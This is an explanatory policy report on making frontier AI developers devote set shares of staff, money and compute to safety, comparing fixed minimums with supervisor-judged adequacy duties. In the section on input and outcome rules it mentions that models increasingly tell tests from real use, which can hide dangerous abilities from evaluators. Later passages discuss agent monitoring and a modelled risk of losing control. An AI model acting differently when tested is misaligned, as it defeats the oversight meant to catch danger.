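# Requiring safety staff and resources at AI developers: conditions set by regulators and funders

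## What a safety staffing or resource condition is, and what AI developers provide now

A safety-resource condition is a requirement, set by someone outside a company, that the company devote certain people, money or computing power to safety. The companies here are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Laws usually identify frontier developers by their revenue and the computing power used to train their models.

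Safety staff at AI developers do several kinds of work. Some test new models for dangerous abilities, such as giving competent help with a biological weapon. Others research alignment, which means making a model act as its developers intend, or build the systems that monitor models while they run. Security staff protect the model files from theft, though people disagree about whether that counts as safety work. Nearly all of this work needs compute, the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. A condition can therefore apply to headcount, budgets or chips.

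No AI law yet appears to set a number for any of these, so most of the evidence on the effects of such conditions comes from other industries and from lending.

### Five ways to write the condition

The sample clauses in this table are invented, to show what each form might look like for an AI developer.

| Form | What it sets | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing floor | A minimum number or ratio of qualified staff | One qualified safety researcher for every ten people who train models |
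| Spending floor | A minimum amount or share of the budget for a stated purpose | 10% of the yearly research budget for safety |
| Compute share | A minimum share of computing power | 15% of research compute for safety, measured each quarter |
| Required named post | A job that somebody must hold, with stated powers | A chief risk officer who reports to the board and can halt a release |
| Adequacy duty | Sufficient resources, with no number and a supervisor who judges sufficiency | Resources that satisfy the regulator, given the risks of the company's models |

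A compute share is a spending floor measured in computing power instead of money. It gets its own row because chips are scarce inside AI companies when money often is not, and because computers can log their own use. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A clause that sets any share also needs to specify what the share is of, since ten percent of the research budget and ten percent of all spending can be very different sums.

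A developer can easily create a named safety post, but its effect depends on what the holder can stop and whether the chief executive can overrule or dismiss them. A duty to provide adequate staff and resources, roughly the approach of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, shifts the difficult decision of how much is enough from the drafter to the supervisor, who must make it case by case. A drafter can also combine these forms, for example by requiring a named officer and adequate staff for that officer.

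Several kinds of outsider could impose any of these conditions, each with different means of enforcement. A legislature can write the condition into law, attach fines to it and, at the extreme, ban a company that ignores it from training models. A regulator can refuse an approval that the company needs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a power of this sort in an essay of 30 November 2026. Under the scheme, as Mathur describes it in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block the release, internal use or even training of a model whose risks they found unacceptable. A licensing body can withhold the licence. Courts usually act after a breach or an injury, but a judge can order a company to hire or spend, or approve a settlement with such terms, and can punish disobedience.

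Private funders set conditions through contracts. A loan agreement can include a covenant, a promise that gives the lender stated rights if the borrower breaks it, such as refusing the next instalment or demanding early repayment. A grant-maker can withhold the next payment. An investor can decline to buy shares or, with enough votes, replace directors.

### Input rules and outcome rules

All five forms are input rules, which govern what a company puts into safety, rather than outcome rules, which govern results such as test performance, incidents or harm.

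A town council can require a public swimming pool to have two lifeguards on duty whenever it is open, which is an input rule. It can instead set an outcome rule, such as requiring staff to reach a dummy on the pool floor within twenty seconds in a surprise drill, or fining the owner for each accident. The council can easily count lifeguards before anyone gets into trouble, but two lifeguards staring at their phones would still satisfy the rule. The drill comes closer to testing what the council cares about, as long as the staff don't know it's a drill. Accidents are what the council wants to prevent, but a badly run pool can go years without one.

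AI regulators face the same difficulties more acutely. Nobody wants to wait for the worst outcomes people fear from AI to happen and then count them. Testing models before release can also miss dangerous abilities, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts. These difficulties explain much of the appeal of input rules, but they aren't evidence that such rules work.

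### Why an outsider might intervene

The basic argument is that a developer pays the whole cost of its safety work but would suffer only part of the harm from a failure. In a made-up example, a safety project costs $100 million and would cut the expected harm from the next model by $300 million, including $60 million that the developer would have borne through lawsuits and lost customers. The project would leave society $200 million better off but the developer $40 million worse off, so a developer that considers only its own finances would drop it.

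Competition further weakens the incentive to spend on safety, because chips and researchers assigned to safety are not building the next product, and competitors may use the delay. Anthropic describes a similar trade-off in its draft share prospectus, as summarized in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It warns that safety research competes with model development for finite compute, money and skilled researchers, that the returns on its safety investments are unclear, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. Companies list as many risks as they can in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. But the warning still carries some weight, because Anthropic markets itself on safety and would presumably rather not have this trade-off.

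The events of 30 November 2026 fit the argument less well. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. He called the delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic accepted this competitive disadvantage without any outsider forcing it to, and its shares rose 15.9% the same day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's share price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had listed eleven days earlier, but it counts against the simplest version of the argument, that any company that slows down is punished at once.

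The economic argument gives a reason to expect too little safety work, but it doesn't show how much would be right. It also doesn't show that input rules are the right remedy, since making developers pay for more of the harm they cause would also encourage safety work.

### What developers have promised

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI publicly promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", which is the best-known figure for safety resources at an AI developer.

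By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, then about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the work who said the team never received anything near the promised amount. The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the problem began. Most said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence after Altman's return, but one said it had existed from the start.

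One of Kahn's sources added that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. If *C* is the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the promise could mean 0.20*C* in each of four years, or 0.05*C* a year, adding up to 0.20*C*. It could also mean 1% or 2% of *C* a year for three years and the rest in the fourth, in which case a team with almost no chips in 2024 was still on schedule. The base was also fixed at its 2023 level, so if OpenAI's total compute later grew tenfold, even the most generous reading would give the team only 2% of the new total. No outside party could withhold anything from OpenAI if it broke the promise, so nobody had to settle what the promise meant.

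In the same month that the team ended, sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Among other things, they agreed to assign "sufficient resources" to keeping those commitments. This is worded like an adequacy duty, but there was no supervisor, so each company was left to judge whether its own resources were sufficient.

Companies then mostly produced documents. Twelve published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. On the criterion for a dedicated executive risk officer, which corresponds to the named post in the table above,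 the median was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% on it, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft, which mention a related role without describing it in detail, scored 25% each. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit.

The marks are based on what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it writes. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the low marks are not due to criteria that nobody could meet.

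In the 2024 version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic estimated that meeting the security standard for its more dangerous models would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks. The estimate did not cover alignment research or most testing. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy as version 3.0, so the figure is better read as what the company expected in 2024 than as a current commitment.

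That rewriting is part of a wider pattern. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine companies, is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A pledge to pause differs from a pledge of resources, but both were voluntary, and the pause pledges weakened where competition would be expected to weaken them.

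Some companies have started asking for rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency alone "is no longer sufficient" and that governments need to play a larger part. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September 2026 for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown.

### What developers provide now

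The clearest current figure is for compute. In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of its own research, including how it divides its chips. Safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute during a sample week, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* dates to 13–20 July. Within the research that AI systems carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic regards both figures as conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* also reports this counting method.

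The 6% is safety research's share of Anthropic's research compute. Anthropic also uses many chips to serve customers, so safety's share of all compute can't be calculated from that figure alone. If research took two-thirds of the total, safety research would get about 4%. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job and publish how all their compute is divided, including what they use to serve customers. In its illustration of a company under no slowdown, research to make models more capable takes 66% of all compute. There is some disagreement about exactly what counts as capability research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers a definition but concedes that the boundaries are fuzzy.

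OpenAI has also published a percentage. Since the summer of 2026 it has run a monitoring system over its riskier training and testing, and it says the overhead is roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). If the monitored work takes 100,000 chip-hours, the monitoring takes about 20,000 more. The match with the 2023 pledge is a coincidence. This 20% covers one safeguard on part of the company's work, so it doesn't show what share of OpenAI's compute serves safety overall. A compute share also leaves out delays. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a two-week halt to some training in the same period while staff hardened the company's research systems, with the largest planned training run still on hold in September.

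Fewer figures are available for staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the public prospectus cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. On 30 November Amodei said that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, some of them senior team leaders. Mathur reports that the first group came mainly from the teams that train and run the models. A hundred people is just under 2% of the September headcount, but Anthropic did not say how many people worked on safety before the move. The old estimate of 5–10% for security would be 265 to 530 people at that headcount. The move shows that a developer can shift experienced engineers into safety work when its chief executive wants to, and presumably it can also shift them back.

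There is little evidence about the other companies beyond outsiders' judgments. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It urged Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer, because it remains unclear which body there could halt a release independently of the executives. It also urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. The institute's panel gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are based on public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, so they predate Anthropic's compute figures and staff moves. They are opinions about how well companies govern themselves, and a company could score badly while employing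 a large safety team that it never talks about.

The biggest gap in disclosure is spending. Anthropic's draft prospectus, at 261 pages of main text, gave no figure for spending on safety research. A rough estimate is possible from the public version. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and applying the 6% safety share from one week in July gives about $540 million for safety compute. The true figure is probably lower, because the base seems to include the chips that serve customers, though Anthropic's cautious way of counting safety compute would make the estimate too low. The estimate also excludes salaries, and that week in July may be very different from the previous six months.

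OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish the figures needed for a similar calculation, such as a count of safety staff, a safety budget, or the share of compute that goes to safety. Anthropic gives compute figures for only one week and no total for safety staff. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access to internal data, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists monitoring these measurements among their tasks. Until those evaluators report, the 6% is Anthropic's own measurement of its work.

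## The case for a fixed minimum share

In the best-known proposal for a fixed share, a paper from October 2023, a group of researchers called on AI companies and governments to spend at least one third of their AI research and development funding on the safety and ethical use of AI. That share is several times the 6% of research compute that Anthropic measured for safety. Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers* lists among the authors Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman. *Science* published a later version of the paper in 2024.

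If a company with Anthropic's figures raised safety's share of research compute from 6% to a third without enlarging its research budget, safety would get about five and a half times as much compute. All other research would fall from 94% to 67%, a cut of 29%. The actual increase for safety would probably be smaller, because "ethical use" is a wider category than the safety research in Anthropic's figure.

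The paper called for governments to hold companies liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, in addition to imposing the spending rule. Some companies objected to the compliance costs and said the liability would be disproportionate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the complaint ridiculous and said sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do.

### Why a number

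A fixed percentage lets outsiders see when a company has fallen short, provided that the rule also defines what the percentage applies to. OpenAI's 20% pledge was badly drafted, but people who knew the work could still say that the Superalignment team received far less than the company had promised. Nobody can make a similar accusation about the "sufficient resources" that sixteen companies promised in Seoul, because no particular level of spending is clearly insufficient.

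A fixed number is also harder to bargain away, both within a company and between a company and its supervisor. A legal minimum would have kept the Superalignment team's chips out of OpenAI's quarterly budget rounds. The most detailed recent proposal for compute shares is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group would ideally have outside assessors estimate the risk at each company, but it expects companies to press those assessors to find their AI safe, and it thinks an institution that can withstand this pressure is hard to build.

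Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). An auditor who checks whether 15% of compute went to safety would feel the same pressure, but giving in would mean signing a false figure, which takes more nerve than writing a generous opinion. This difference matters less if a company can reach 15% by relabelling existing work as safety.

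A common percentage also gives officials little room for favouritism. The AI Futures Project points out that a government could pressure risk assessors to punish a company it dislikes, but could not single out that company with compute rules that apply to every frontier company. An equal percentage isn't always an equal burden, though, because giving up 15% of its chips may hurt a company that is trying to catch up more than it would hurt the leader.

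Finally, a regulator can enforce a minimum share before anyone gets hurt. If a company's computer logs for January to March show that 4% of its computing went to safety work instead of the required 15%, the regulator can act in April, without waiting for an accident or proving that one was likely. However, a company can meet the required share and still do the safety work badly.

### The race between two companies

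The economic argument for outside intervention gets stronger when two companies compete. In a hypothetical example, companies A and B compete for $10 billion in profit. Each can give safety 20% of its research compute, or cut that to 5% and use the difference to improve its products. If both make the same choice, each earns $5 billion. If only one cuts, it earns $8 billion and its rival earns $2 billion.

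Cutting also raises the chance of a serious accident, and an accident at either company hurts both, because customers lose trust in AI and governments tighten restrictions. Each company that cuts therefore adds $2 billion to A's expected losses and $2 billion to B's. The table shows what is left for each company, in billions of dollars.

| | B keeps 20% | B cuts to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps 20% | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 6 |
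| A cuts to 5% | A 6, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If company B keeps its safety work, company A earns 6 by cutting its own and 5 by keeping it. If B cuts, A earns 1 by cutting and nothing by keeping. A is better off cutting either way, and so is B, so both cut and earn 1 each, when they would have earned 5 each if both had kept their safety work. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless or badly informed.

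If both companies obey a legal floor of 20%, only the top left cell of the table remains possible. They will obey only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from cheating, which is $1 billion here whatever the rival does. A fine slightly above $1 billion is enough if auditors catch every breach, but it has to exceed $2 billion if they catch half. Both companies gain from the floor, since each one's payoff rises from 1 to 5, and everyone else avoids harm that these payoffs don't include.

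The result depends on how the business gained by cutting safety resources compares with the accident losses. A company that cuts wins $3 billion of business from its rival and bears $2 billion of extra accident losses itself. If those losses were $4 billion, neither company would cut even without a law, so the floor would change nothing. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model, after which its shares rose, looks more like this second case than the first. Other behaviour fits the dilemma better. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump responded by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. One possible answer, based on the table, is that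 a rule binding every competitor can leave each of them better off. Still, a chief executive risks very little by agreeing in public, so the episode is only weak evidence that they would all accept a floor.

Companies could also try to reach the top left cell by contract. California state senator Scott Wiener and other state lawmakers have asked them to negotiate a slowdown agreement with each other that third parties would verify, according to a press release from Wiener's office. Without a penalty, though, each company would have the same reason to break the agreement as it had to cut safety.

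A floor also has to cover every serious rival. If a third company outside the law can cut safety freely, it can win business from both A and B, and they'll press the government to relax the rule. The usual worry is about Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project thinks American limits would still help, partly because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less capable. That argument depends on slowing American progress, which a floor wouldn't do if it took compute from customers and left capability research alone.

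The race argument supports setting the same minimum share for every developer, but it doesn't establish what that share should be. A 10% floor that everyone obeyed would remove the gain from undercutting just as a 33% floor would.

### Becker's bill in California

The proposal closest to becoming law is the Frontier AI Safety Act, which Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, announced in autumn 2026. It would require major AI developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. Becker also held a two-day forum with AI experts on the safety research that companies do and the gaps in it, so parts of the bill may still be undecided.

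KALW doesn't specify a percentage or define safety research. A percentage "of their research" could also refer to money, staff or compute. The choice matters because a company could meet a staffing percentage while giving its safety researchers very few chips, which is roughly what OpenAI's Superalignment team complained of.

The bill's status is also unclear. KALW's headline says Becker is about to introduce it, but the report below says that it "was introduced". Jefferson Public Radio reports that legislators can propose new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, so Becker had probably announced the bill but not yet filed it.

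Verification could build on two new California laws. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Becker's bill could have these auditors check safety shares too, though tracing how a company used its chips takes different skills from judging whether a model is dangerous.

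California's politicians clearly want more AI law, but support for a minimum safety share is much less certain. At a hearing on 27 October, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills once the legislature returned (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). On 18 November Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts. The panel proposed independent audits, emergency shutdown powers and a requirement that companies disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, but none of the recommendations that Jefferson Public Radio lists is a minimum safety share.

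The panel would also let the state cap the compute that a company uses to have AI systems do AI research. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, supports the plan and calls it much stronger than anything a government had proposed before. The cap and Becker's minimum share for safety research would work better together than either would alone. Under the cap alone, a company could sell the spare compute to customers and give none of it to safety research. Becker's share would guarantee compute for safety, but without the cap a company could take that compute from customers and keep automating its research at full speed.

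### Who gives up the compute, and when

Any increase in the safety share has to come from other uses, and policy documents rarely specify which ones. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to monitor their models and submit to audits. The accord reserves no compute for safety research, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

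Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to examine whether compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. The model covers one company from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. In the model, there is a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI along the way.

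Each use of compute has diminishing returns. The pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving its share slows it to 71% of its former pace and, because total compute keeps growing, delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months. (By the same rule, the 29% cut in the one-third example above would slow research by about 16%.) Half of safety learning goes on without any dedicated compute, for instance through studying models already in use. If *s* is the safety share in percent, the speed of learning relative to the start is

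½ + ½ √(*s*/5)

Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by about a fifth.

The danger at any moment has two parts. One builds up with each month spent at a given level of capability, because a model in use has repeated chances to cause trouble. The other comes with each increase in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Safety knowledge, *S*, multiplies both by e<sup>−*S*</sup>, so knowledge gained early reduces all later danger.

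Gan then supposes that a regulator wants the lowest possible risk within two limits. One limits how much service customers lose, and the other prevents any capability from arriving more than twelve months late, since a rival could overtake the company. The value customers get also grows with the square root of their compute share, so if all the extra safety compute comes from that share and it falls from 45% to *i*%, they lose a fraction 1 − √(*i*/45) of the value they would have had during the period. The risks in this table are Gan's results for constant shares, and the compute shares follow from that formula.

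| Customer services lost | Safety share of all compute | Safety share of research compute | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 9% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 15% | 23% | 58% |
| 34.5% | 31% | 38% | 41% |
| 69.1% | 46% | 48% | 31% |

The 2023 proposal falls between the two middle rows. One third of research compute would be 25% of all compute in this model, and customers would lose about a quarter of the service value.

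Taking compute for safety from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives. At the 15% safety share, each unit moved this way therefore cuts risk by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research would release when it finished. If customers could use all those chips at once, the compute for safety should come from customers. If they could use none of them, capability research should give up some compute too, and the best constant rule cuts its share of compute from 50% to about 41%.

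Where the extra safety compute should come from also depends on how much of a developer's compute goes to research at the start. If that share is above 64%, the developer gives up less by taking compute from capability research than from customers, however much customers can use. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this that the extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. But the 73% also includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

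Gan's results give only qualified support to a constant share. Each rule compared here reduces services by 11.5%, and customers bear all of that loss. A constant 15% of compute for safety lowers the risk to 58%. A share that starts at 26% and drops to 5% once models are three tenths of the way to the final capability lowers it to 52%. The best twelve-step rule, which starts at more than a third and falls to 5% by the halfway point, lowers it to 51%. Early safety work does better because its results last and because customers lose less when compute is taken from them while models are weaker. Still, the constant share achieves more than two thirds of the twelve-step rule's reduction, and it would be far easier to write into law.

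The AI Futures Project proposes starting with a safety minimum of around 5% of compute, low enough to do little damage if companies spent all of it on capability research. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code, so any company that used the safety compute to get ahead would be sharing its gains with competitors. If the arrangement worked, the government would raise the minimum to perhaps 25% and require that 70% of compute serve outside customers, leaving 5% for capability research.

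Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree partly because Gan assumes that the regulator can already see and enforce each use of compute, while the AI Futures Project wants a trial period because regulators can't yet do that. They also differ on when extra time is most valuable. The AI Futures Project criticises constant-share slowdowns because they gain most of their time while models are still fairly weak. It would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan finds that safety work would have to become more than about three times as productive over the period to justify raising safety compute relative to customer compute. Such a large increase seems possible if AI systems take over most of the research.

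Gan's model assumes that safety compute reduces risk, so its results aren't evidence that it does. The 75% comes from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a twelve-month pause at the beginning would cut the risk to 40%. If the danger continues at full strength after the 18 months, a constant safety share of about 15% leaves the risk above 99%. The model also leaves out how a rival would respond, so it can't test the race argument. It is more useful for comparing ways to divide compute than for predicting their results.

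### Why one third and not one tenth

The obvious objection to a fixed share is that nobody can show that one third is right and one tenth is wrong, because nobody knows how much risk each extra unit of safety work removes. Gan's table doesn't settle the choice either, because each additional point of safety compute brings less benefit than the one before, but the benefit doesn't suddenly stop at any level. Which row to choose depends on how much service people would give up for a lower risk, which is a political question.

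Supporters can reply that lawmakers often have to set a number they can't derive, and that a rough number only has to be better than none. No one can prove that a speed limit of 30 is better than 28, but a town with a limit of 30 is probably safer than a town without one, and the council can change the number if accidents continue. Minimum nurse ratios in hospitals and India's rule that large companies spend 2% of their profits on social causes also set exact cutoffs for matters of degree.

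One of Gan's results supports this reply. Gan tried thirteen versions of how safety research might work, varying factors such as how productive it is and whether its lessons carry over to stronger models. In the ten where safety work doesn't also advance capability, with lost services limited to 11.5%, a constant share chosen in advance left the risk at most 0.15 percentage points higher than the best constant share chosen with full knowledge did. When safety work did advance capability, not knowing this raised the risk by up to 5.9 points. So a regulator that has decided how much service customers can lose may not need to know much about how well safety research works before it sets the share, but it does need to know how much of that research also makes models more powerful.

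The reply is much stronger for a low minimum than for a high one. Raising safety's share of research compute from 6% to 10% would cut the compute for a company's other research by about 4%, which would slow that research by about 2% under Gan's square-root rule. Little would be lost if the increase turned out to be pointless. A jump to one third would take several times as much compute from other research, and it might leave a company with more safety compute than its researchers could use well. That figure needs better evidence than anyone has offered so far.

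Promising to revise the number later also has drawbacks. If only the legislature can change the share, it may be out of date within a year because AI companies change what they use compute for so quickly. If a regulator can change it quickly, companies will argue before every revision that their circumstances justify a lower share, and the number will no longer be hard to argue down. A law could let the regulator raise the share but require a vote of the legislature to lower it. That would protect the minimum from steady lobbying, but it would also make it harder to correct a share that was initially set too high.

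## The case for a duty of adequate resources, judged by a supervisor

Under a duty of adequate resources, a company has to provide more if the risks from its models grow. The legislature doesn't need to vote again, because the law sets no percentage to revise.

Developers' safety needs differ a great deal. If a law required 10% of research staff to work on safety, two companies with 1,000 research staff each would both need 100 safety staff. One might sell a chatbot that is a year behind the leaders, while the other lets thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) write and run code on its computers all night. A safety staff of 100 may be more than the chatbot company can use and too few to monitor the other company's agents.

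Needs also change quickly. A lawmaker drafting a safety budget in 2024 would probably not have allowed for the monitoring system that OpenAI started running in 2026.

A supervisor can also ask whether safety researchers have the skill, time, information and authority that their work needs, which a headcount doesn't show. A company could meet a staffing floor with 100 safety researchers even if most were new graduates and the team had only four days to test each model, no access to the version without safeguards and no way to delay a release.

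### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as humans losing control of a model or using it to help with biological weapons. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers these risks.

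The Code requires a company to spread responsibility for risk across several levels. In the arrangement it treats as sufficient, a board committee oversees risk management. The executives who run research and products answer for the risks of that work. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and must not also run research or products. Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the system works. Smaller companies can use a simpler version.

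Measure 8.2 requires management to oversee the allocation of resources "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models" to the people with these responsibilities. The resources include staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. A rule that covered only budgets would leave out access to information, and even a well-funded safety team can do little about a training run it doesn't know about.

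The Code is more specific about the teams that test models. Their members should have a relevant doctorate, about three years' experience or something equivalent. They should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough compute to repeat their tests. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. A drafter can therefore specify an amount for one task, where experience supports it, without specifying the total resources required.

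The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists twenty-one companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list. Meta refused to sign and said that the Code restricts innovation, according to Euronews (2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the resource measure. Yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI in its 2026 index, almost a year after the Code came out. If nobody checks, a company can sign an adequacy duty without meeting it.

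Signing the Code also has limited legal force. The European Commission describes it as voluntary guidance that adds no obligations to the AI Act, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. The Commission checks whether signatories follow the Code, while other companies must show by other means that they comply with the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's and warns that they may face more requests for information. So a signatory that gives its safety team too few resources breaks the Code, but the Commission would presumably have to show a breach of the Act itself to fine it.

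The Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to fine model providers. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force six days earlier, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment software but did not delay the power to fine, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

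The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, sent its first formal information requests later that month. They covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq's list does not include safety staffing or budgets, so it is too early to know how the AI Office will interpret "appropriate" resources.

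### How a nuclear licence does it

British nuclear regulation has a much more developed version of this duty. Licence Condition 36 requires the operator of a nuclear site to "provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources" for safe operation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces it, and *LC 36*, its guide for inspectors, updated in April 2026, explains what to look for.

The operator first works out what could go wrong on the site, then which tasks keep those dangers under control, and what knowledge and how many people the tasks require. It documents the posts that safety depends on in a list called the "nuclear baseline". The operator has to justify the size of the organisation from this analysis rather than list its existing staff and call them adequate.

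The operator then fills the posts with what the industry calls suitably qualified and experienced people. Contractors can do some of the work, but the operator must keep enough in-house expertise to understand and oversee it.

Under the same condition, an operator that wants to cut posts or reorganise a department must first classify the change by how badly safety could suffer if it went wrong, and then justify it in writing. A more dangerous change needs more analysis and tougher internal challenge. An operator that wanted to merge two maintenance teams of six into one team of eight, for example, would have to show that eight people could still cover nights, holidays and emergencies. Inspectors also watch for "salami slicing", in which managers make a large cut through a series of small ones that each look harmless. The same controls apply to changes on the board.

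ONR can require an operator to submit its arrangements for approval, and once they are approved, the operator can't change them without ONR's agreement. ONR can also order an operator to halt a reorganisation, and the operator then can't restart it without ONR's consent.

In the United States, section 50.54(m) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules sets a minimum number of licensed operators per shift. A plant with a single reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators while the reactor runs, and one of each while it is shut down. An inspector can check this from the roster. But the rule covers only licensed operators, so a plant can meet it and still have too few engineers or maintenance staff.

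A fixed crew also makes most sense when plants are alike. In 2024 the commission proposed a separate set of rules, Part 53, under which companies with newer reactor designs could use analysis to justify their own staffing plans. AI developers are more like those companies, because they organise their work differently from one another and the work changes every few months.

### A baseline for an AI developer

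A developer could draw up a similar document. The posts and numbers in this table are invented.

| Task | Posts | What the staff need | If posts are empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test new models for dangerous abilities | 12, including 3 biologists | The model without safeguards; 20 working days | The release waits |
| Watch AI agents inside the company | 10 | Live records of what agents do; power to shut them down | Fewer agents run |
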